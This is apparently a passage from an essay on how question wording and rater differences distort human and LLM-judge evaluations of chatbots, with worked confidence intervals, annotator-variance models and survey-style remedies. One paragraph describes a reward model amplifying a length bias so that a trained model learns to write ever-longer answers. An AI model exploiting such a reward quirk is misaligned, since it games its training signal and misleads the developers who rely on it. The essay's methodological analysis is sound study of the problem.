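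A shift caused by question wording cancels out of a comparison between two systems only if it is the same size for both. Even if the wording makes raters equally stricter towards both systems, their rates may shift by different amounts. Suppose a wording raises the odds of a "harmful" label by half for every answer. A chatbot with 50% of its answers labelled harmful moves to 60%, while one at 5% moves to about 7%, so the gap grows from 45 points to 53, although the ranking stays the same.

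The ranking of two systems may change if the wording changes what raters look for and one system has more of it. Malaviya and colleagues found this with model judges, though not with people. Without any context about the user, the judges preferred Gemini 1.5 Flash to GPT-4o by 53% to 39%. With the context, they preferred GPT-4o by 54% to 46%, even though they were judging the same answers. Their preference between Gemma and Jamba also flipped. A developer who used only one version would have reported a winner without seeing that the result depended on the context.

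Measuring a trend requires an instrument that stays the same and affects the results in the same way over time. The gap between the General Social Survey's two names for welfare hardly changed in 20 years, so either name would give about the same trend. The gap between its two names for crime policy shrank from about 12 points to 8, so they would give estimates of the trend about 4 points apart. A developer who uses an LLM judge may not know that the instrument has changed, because the provider can update the model without changing its name. Rating a sample of last year's outputs again, alongside the new ones, would reveal such a change.

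A shared shift does no harm when the ratings are used to train a reward model, because the formula uses only differences between scores.

 

Training can amplify a wording effect that is tied to a feature of the outputs, such as length. Suppose the wording leads raters to pick the longer of two otherwise equal answers 53% of the time. The reward model will then score the longer answer about 0.12 higher. In an evaluation, the effect stays at 3 percentage points. In training, the developer searches for outputs with high scores, so the model may learn to write longer and longer answers. More ratings under the same wording would only make the reward model's estimate of the length bonus more precise.

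### How wording widens an interval

An invented evaluation shows how much wording can affect a comparison between two models. Model A beats model B in 54% of 1,000 comparisons, each with a different prompt and rater. If *p* is the win rate and *n* is the number of comparisons, one win-or-lose result has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*), so the average of *n* independent results has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*.

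Now suppose the developer could have used many reasonable wordings, and that their true win rates have a standard deviation of *s*. If she picks one at random, its rate will differ from the average over all of them by an error with variance *s*². If she spreads the comparisons evenly over *k* wordings, those errors partly cancel and the variance falls to *s*²/*k*. The two sources of error are independent, so their variances add:

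SE² = *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *s*²/*k*

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors (SE) either side of 54%. With *s* at 3 points, the results are:

| Comparisons | Wordings | Standard error (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1, ignoring *s* | 1.6 | 50.9% to 57.1% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 3.4 | 47.4% to 60.6% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 3.0 | 48.0% to 60.0% |
| 1,000 | 9 | 1.9 | 50.3% to 57.7% |

With one wording, the developer can't rule out a tie, and collecting ten times as many comparisons barely helps. Spreading the same number of ratings across nine wordings helps a great deal.

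The 3 points are an assumption. They are close to the spread between layouts when people labelled tweets, but that was a spread in levels, and nobody has measured the equivalent for chatbot win rates. A developer would struggle to estimate *s* from her own nine results, because each wording would get only about 111 comparisons. Chance alone would give the nine win rates a standard deviation of 4.7 points, compared with 5.6 if wording mattered as much as assumed. If she observed 5.6 and allowed for having only nine results, her interval would run from about 49.7% to 58.3%, which again includes a tie.

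The formula also treats the wordings as a random sample of the reasonable ones. Nine light edits of one sentence would probably share its slant, so the interval would be too narrow. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) describes a related mistake, known in psychology as the fixed-effect fallacy, of treating sampled materials as if they were fixed. It also warns that someone who collects a single output per prompt may make the opposite error and mistake a model's ordinary randomness for an effect of the prompt.

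*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) uses a longer version of the formula, with terms for the items, the judges, repeated runs and their interactions. In one test, LLM judges scored matches from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard on which people vote between two chatbots' answers. With 2,000 matches, intervals based on one judge and one prompt contained the average over all the judges and prompts only 78% of the time, instead of the intended 95%. They contained it less often as the number of matches grew, because the intervals shrank around the result for one particular setup. The same happens in the invented example, where an interval that ignores *s* would contain the average over wordings about 64% of the time with 1,000 comparisons and 25% with 10,000.

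Wording was often a minor problem in Messing's data, however. In a safety test, the choice of judge accounted for 44% of the variance in the overall result, and the prompt's wording for less than 0.5%. A further 12% came from prompts affecting judges differently. In a multiple-choice exam, all prompt effects combined accounted for 2.7%. That figure excludes one prompt that didn't ask for a letter as the answer, which led to many replies being cut off. If Messing had kept that prompt and marked those replies wrong, the share would have been 70%.

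So *s* depends heavily on which wordings count as reasonable. Messing requires them to keep the same task or scoring guide, content, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring method. This rule easily excludes the faulty exam prompt. It is harder to apply to "Which answer is more helpful?" and "Which answer would you rather receive?", which some people would call paraphrases and others different questions.

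### Separating the sources of disagreement

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, offer a way to think about everything else that moves a rating. They start from the survey researcher's model, in which an answer is a true value plus an error. In labelling, the true value belongs to the item and not to the person answering. For annotator *i*, item *j* and occasion *t*, they write:

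*Y*\*ᵢⱼₜ = *μ*ⱼ + *β*ⱼ + *ρ*ᵢ + *σ*ᵢⱼₜ

Here *μ* stands for the item's true label and *β* for its difficulty. For example, a sentence about "a bird in a cage that can talk" is hard for everyone, because it is unclear whether the bird or the cage talks. *ρ* stands for the annotator's lasting tendencies, such as expertise or carelessness, and *σ* for passing influences, such as tiredness. The total is a tendency to give the correct label, which a further formula converts into a probability.

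For questions that may have no single correct label, Chew and colleagues replace *μ*ⱼ with *μ*ⱼ + *δ*ᵢⱼ, where *δ* is a stable difference in how an annotator understands an item. Two people might consistently disagree about whether "You're being ridiculous" is offensive without either making a mistake by her own standard. If someone considers sarcasm offensive but keeps failing to notice it, her errors are mistakes by her own standard and belong in *ρ*.

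The model has no term for the instrument, and Chew and colleagues leave the effects of task design to future work. A natural extension would add one term for a wording's effect on every item and another for its effect on particular items. In a comparison between two systems that use the same rating scale, the first term would cancel, but the second would cancel only if its average were the same for both systems.

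Chew and colleagues tested their model on 500 pairs of sentences. Four annotators had said whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and had explained each answer. Two months later, the same four people judged whether each label and explanation made sense, without knowing who had given it. Chew and colleagues conclude that the disagreements mostly reflect stable differences between people rather than shared difficulty with certain items.

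The evidence for this is weak. By the paper's own criterion, individual truth would produce much more variation between labellers, and between pairs of labeller and judge, than between items. The estimated variances were 0.02 for labellers, 0.23 for pairs and 0.94 for items. Only the variance between judges was larger, at 1.16, and that may only mean that some of the four judges accepted more explanations than others. The evidence about passing influences is weaker still, since the two "occasions" in that analysis were two ways of scoring the same label as an error. The model is a useful list of sources of variation to separate, but separating them convincingly requires more annotators who label the same items more than once.

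### When raters understand "helpful" differently

*δ* is the hardest of these terms to detect. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third practical enough to act on.

Suppose 100 raters are asked which of two answers is more helpful, a thorough one or a kind one. Sixty take "helpful" to mean informative and choose the thorough answer, and forty take it to mean supportive and choose the kind one. The developer gets the same 60% if she asks again next month, swaps the order of the answers, or asks which is "of more help". Every rater passes every consistency check, and a reward model trained on their choices scores the thorough answer about 0.4 higher. But the 60% measures how many people in this pool took "helpful" to mean informative, and a pool with the opposite mix would give 40%.

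Consistency checks look for answers that change, so they miss differences between raters who each interpret a word in their own way but do so consistently. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest looking for differential item functioning, which occurs when groups who rate most items alike rate particular items differently. This works best when the researcher knows which groups to compare, but people who share an understanding of "helpful" may have no age, country or profession in common. Asking raters how they understood the wording is more direct, as Sytsma and Livengood showed with the question about whom a speaker was "talking about".

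If raters give different answers because they want different things from a chatbot, a developer might personalise it. If they have only understood the question differently, the developer should fix the question. In practice, the developer may have to do some of both, since "helpful" has no official meaning and replacing it with "informative" imposes a decision about what the chatbot should be good at.

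### What the remedies can and cannot do

Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024), in *Position: Insights from Survey Methodology can Improve Training Data*, argue that AI developers are repeating problems that survey researchers have studied for decades. A labelling task looks much like a web survey, and raters can misread it, take shortcuts or react to what came before. But survey respondents usually answer a set of questions about themselves and then stop, while raters judge many similar items and often continue for as long as they like. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter think the comparison is closest for RLHF, because its raters give opinions.

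Much of their advice is easy to follow. They recommend using language that a 13- or 14-year-old could read and putting definitions in the question itself, because survey respondents rarely click on links to them. They say they know of no research on whether these rules improve labels. Survey research is useful for identifying what might go wrong, but it seems less reliable for predicting the direction of an effect, since the same change of layout had opposite effects on offensive-language labels in the tweet-labelling experiments.

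The main remedies detect different things:

| Remedy | What it can reveal or reduce | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| **Randomised wordings** | How far the average result depends on wording | Which wording is right, and any misunderstanding they all cause |
| **Repeated items** | Raters whose answers vary | Stable misunderstandings, and answers repeated from memory |
| **Cognitive interviews** | How people understand the question | How common each understanding is among all raters |
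| **"No preference" option** | Raters who know that they have no preference | Raters who choose anyway |
| **Supplied context** | Disagreement that comes from imagining different users | Disagreement about what a given user needs |
| **Anchoring vignettes** | Different uses of the same scale | Different understandings of the vignettes themselves |
| **Full reporting** | Choices that other researchers can question and test | Effects of choices that nobody tests |

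In a cognitive interview, a researcher asks people to explain a question in their own words or to think aloud while answering. This is the most direct way to find raters who take "helpful" to mean "kind". But it is slow, and a dozen interviews can show that a misunderstanding exists without showing whether it affects 5% of raters or 50%. Researchers can also randomly assign half of the raters to see "helpful" and half to see "informative". The difference between the two groups' answers shows how much the ambiguity matters.

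Adding a "no preference" option may have only a small effect on results. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter cite a labelling experiment in which fewer than 3% of labellers chose "don't know" and the overall distribution of labels stayed the same. In another project, models did worse on the kinds of text where labellers marked more items as uncertain, so the option can be informative even if it is rarely used. Leaving it out tends to move results closer to a tie. If 20% of raters have no preference and their forced choices split evenly, a model that wins 54% of all choices wins 55% among raters with a preference. The developer should also distinguish "equally good" from "I can't tell", because only the first is a judgement about the answers.

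Supplying context changes the question as well as clarifying it. A rater who knows that the user has high blood pressure judges what would suit that user rather than most people. The result then depends on which users the developer invents. When Malaviya and colleagues asked people to check their model-written follow-up questions, the majority considered only about 76% of them important. Leaving context out is not neutral either. A model judge rated GPT-4o's default answers as better suited to Western users and to people with higher incomes, although its ratings for income agreed only weakly with human ratings.

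Context also raised agreement among model judges by 8 to 11 points when the answers stayed the same, and the judges almost stopped declaring ties. People, by contrast, declared more ties in two of the three pairs of models. Malaviya and colleagues suspect that the model judges check each stated requirement and magnify small differences. If so, some of the extra agreement comes from a shared method that may be wrong.

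Anchoring vignettes are fixed examples that every rater scores along with the new items, to correct for differences in how raters use the scale. Suppose one rater scores a new answer 70 for helpfulness and a fixed answer 80, while a second rater scores them 60 and 50. Compared with the fixed answer, the second rater thinks more highly of the new one, even though her raw score for it is lower. The method assumes that both raters see the fixed answer in the same way, which fails if they understand "helpful" differently. A developer could test for this with two fixed answers, one informative but cold and the other kind but short on information. Whichever a rater scores higher would be a clue to what she takes "helpful" to mean.

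Others can try a different wording only if researchers report the whole instrument, though reporting it corrects nothing by itself. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter want developers to publish their instructions, examples, test questions and exact prompts, along with information about the labellers. Eckman (2025) repeats this advice in a short checklist for practitioners, which also includes paying labellers adequately and testing the instructions. For LLM judges, Reiter and colleagues add the model's version, the temperature and the date. Pollsters who have joined a transparency scheme in the United States have a better record than those who haven't, though careful pollsters may just be more likely to join. Messing examined ten AI benchmarks and found that none separated out the variation due to prompts.

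### Average, defend one wording or specify the context

Researchers who agree that wording matters still disagree about how to deal with it. Messing proposes averaging over several prompts and judges. On the Chatbot Arena matches, this raised agreement with the human voter from 67.0% to 72.5% when judges gave scores, and from 68.3% to 69.6% when they picked a winner. Averaging also makes a leaderboard harder to game. If a developer tries nine wordings whose scores have a standard deviation of 3 points and reports the best, she can expect to gain about 4.5 points over the average from wording alone, enough to raise a 50% win rate to 54%.

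But averaging results across wordings makes sense only when the wordings are different ways of asking the same question. Suppose model A wins 60% of comparisons when judges are asked which answer is more informative, and 40% when they are asked which is more supportive. The average is a tie, even though model A wins on informativeness and loses on supportiveness.

The alternative is to decide what the evaluation should measure, write a question that measures it, test that people understand the question, and defend the wording. Survey researchers spend weeks or months on this before a large survey. In the invented evaluation, a developer who does this can report the narrower interval, 50.9% to 57.1%, because she is claiming only that A wins under this wording. In generalizability theory's terms, she is treating the wording as fixed rather than as a random draw. But readers will forget the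 qualification and remember that A is better. She should also choose the wording before she sees any results, or she will be tempted to defend whichever wording favours her model.

Specifying the context replaces one verdict with several. Model A might be better for beginners and model B for experts, which a general question would not reveal however it was worded. Chew and colleagues similarly advise developers to clarify confusing items and aim for one label if those items cause most of the disagreement, but to keep the whole distribution of answers if raters have stable and different standards. Someone who must choose a single model to release still has to decide how much weight to give each kind of user and rater.

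Another option is to keep the data unchanged and use a statistical model with separate terms for each rater and item. Ghafouri and colleagues are right that this would not be enough, because extra terms can't fix a bad question. The model could still help locate the problem, but only if the data include the repeated items and varied wordings needed to estimate its terms separately.

These approaches conflict less once the developer states her claim. A sensible order is to decide on the criterion, specify the user if the answer depends on who the user is, and then average over wordings that express that criterion equally well.

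### Whether the checks cost too much

The usual objection to these checks is their cost. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating a small share of the items, but concede that nobody knows how little checking would be enough to make a real difference. Repeating 5% of 1,000 comparisons, for example, would be cheap but would reveal little. If raters agreed with themselves on 80% of the 50 repeats, the margin of error would be about 11 percentage points either way. With 20 raters, each would see only two or three repeats, too few to identify the unreliable raters.

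Randomising the wording is better value, because the developer collects the same number of ratings and pays extra only to write and test the alternatives. With LLM judges, every extra prompt or judge applied to the same items costs more, and the gains in precision shrink quickly. In Messing's safety test, using three prompts and three judges cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the original cost. Using the full set of prompts, judges and repeats cut it by only another 5% at 120 times the cost.

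Some evaluations don't need the checks. With 1,000 comparisons, one wording and a spread of 3 points between wordings, a model that wins more than about 57% of the time is ahead even after allowing for wording, and 80% is far above that threshold. The money is better spent on checking close results, absolute levels and ratings that will train a model.
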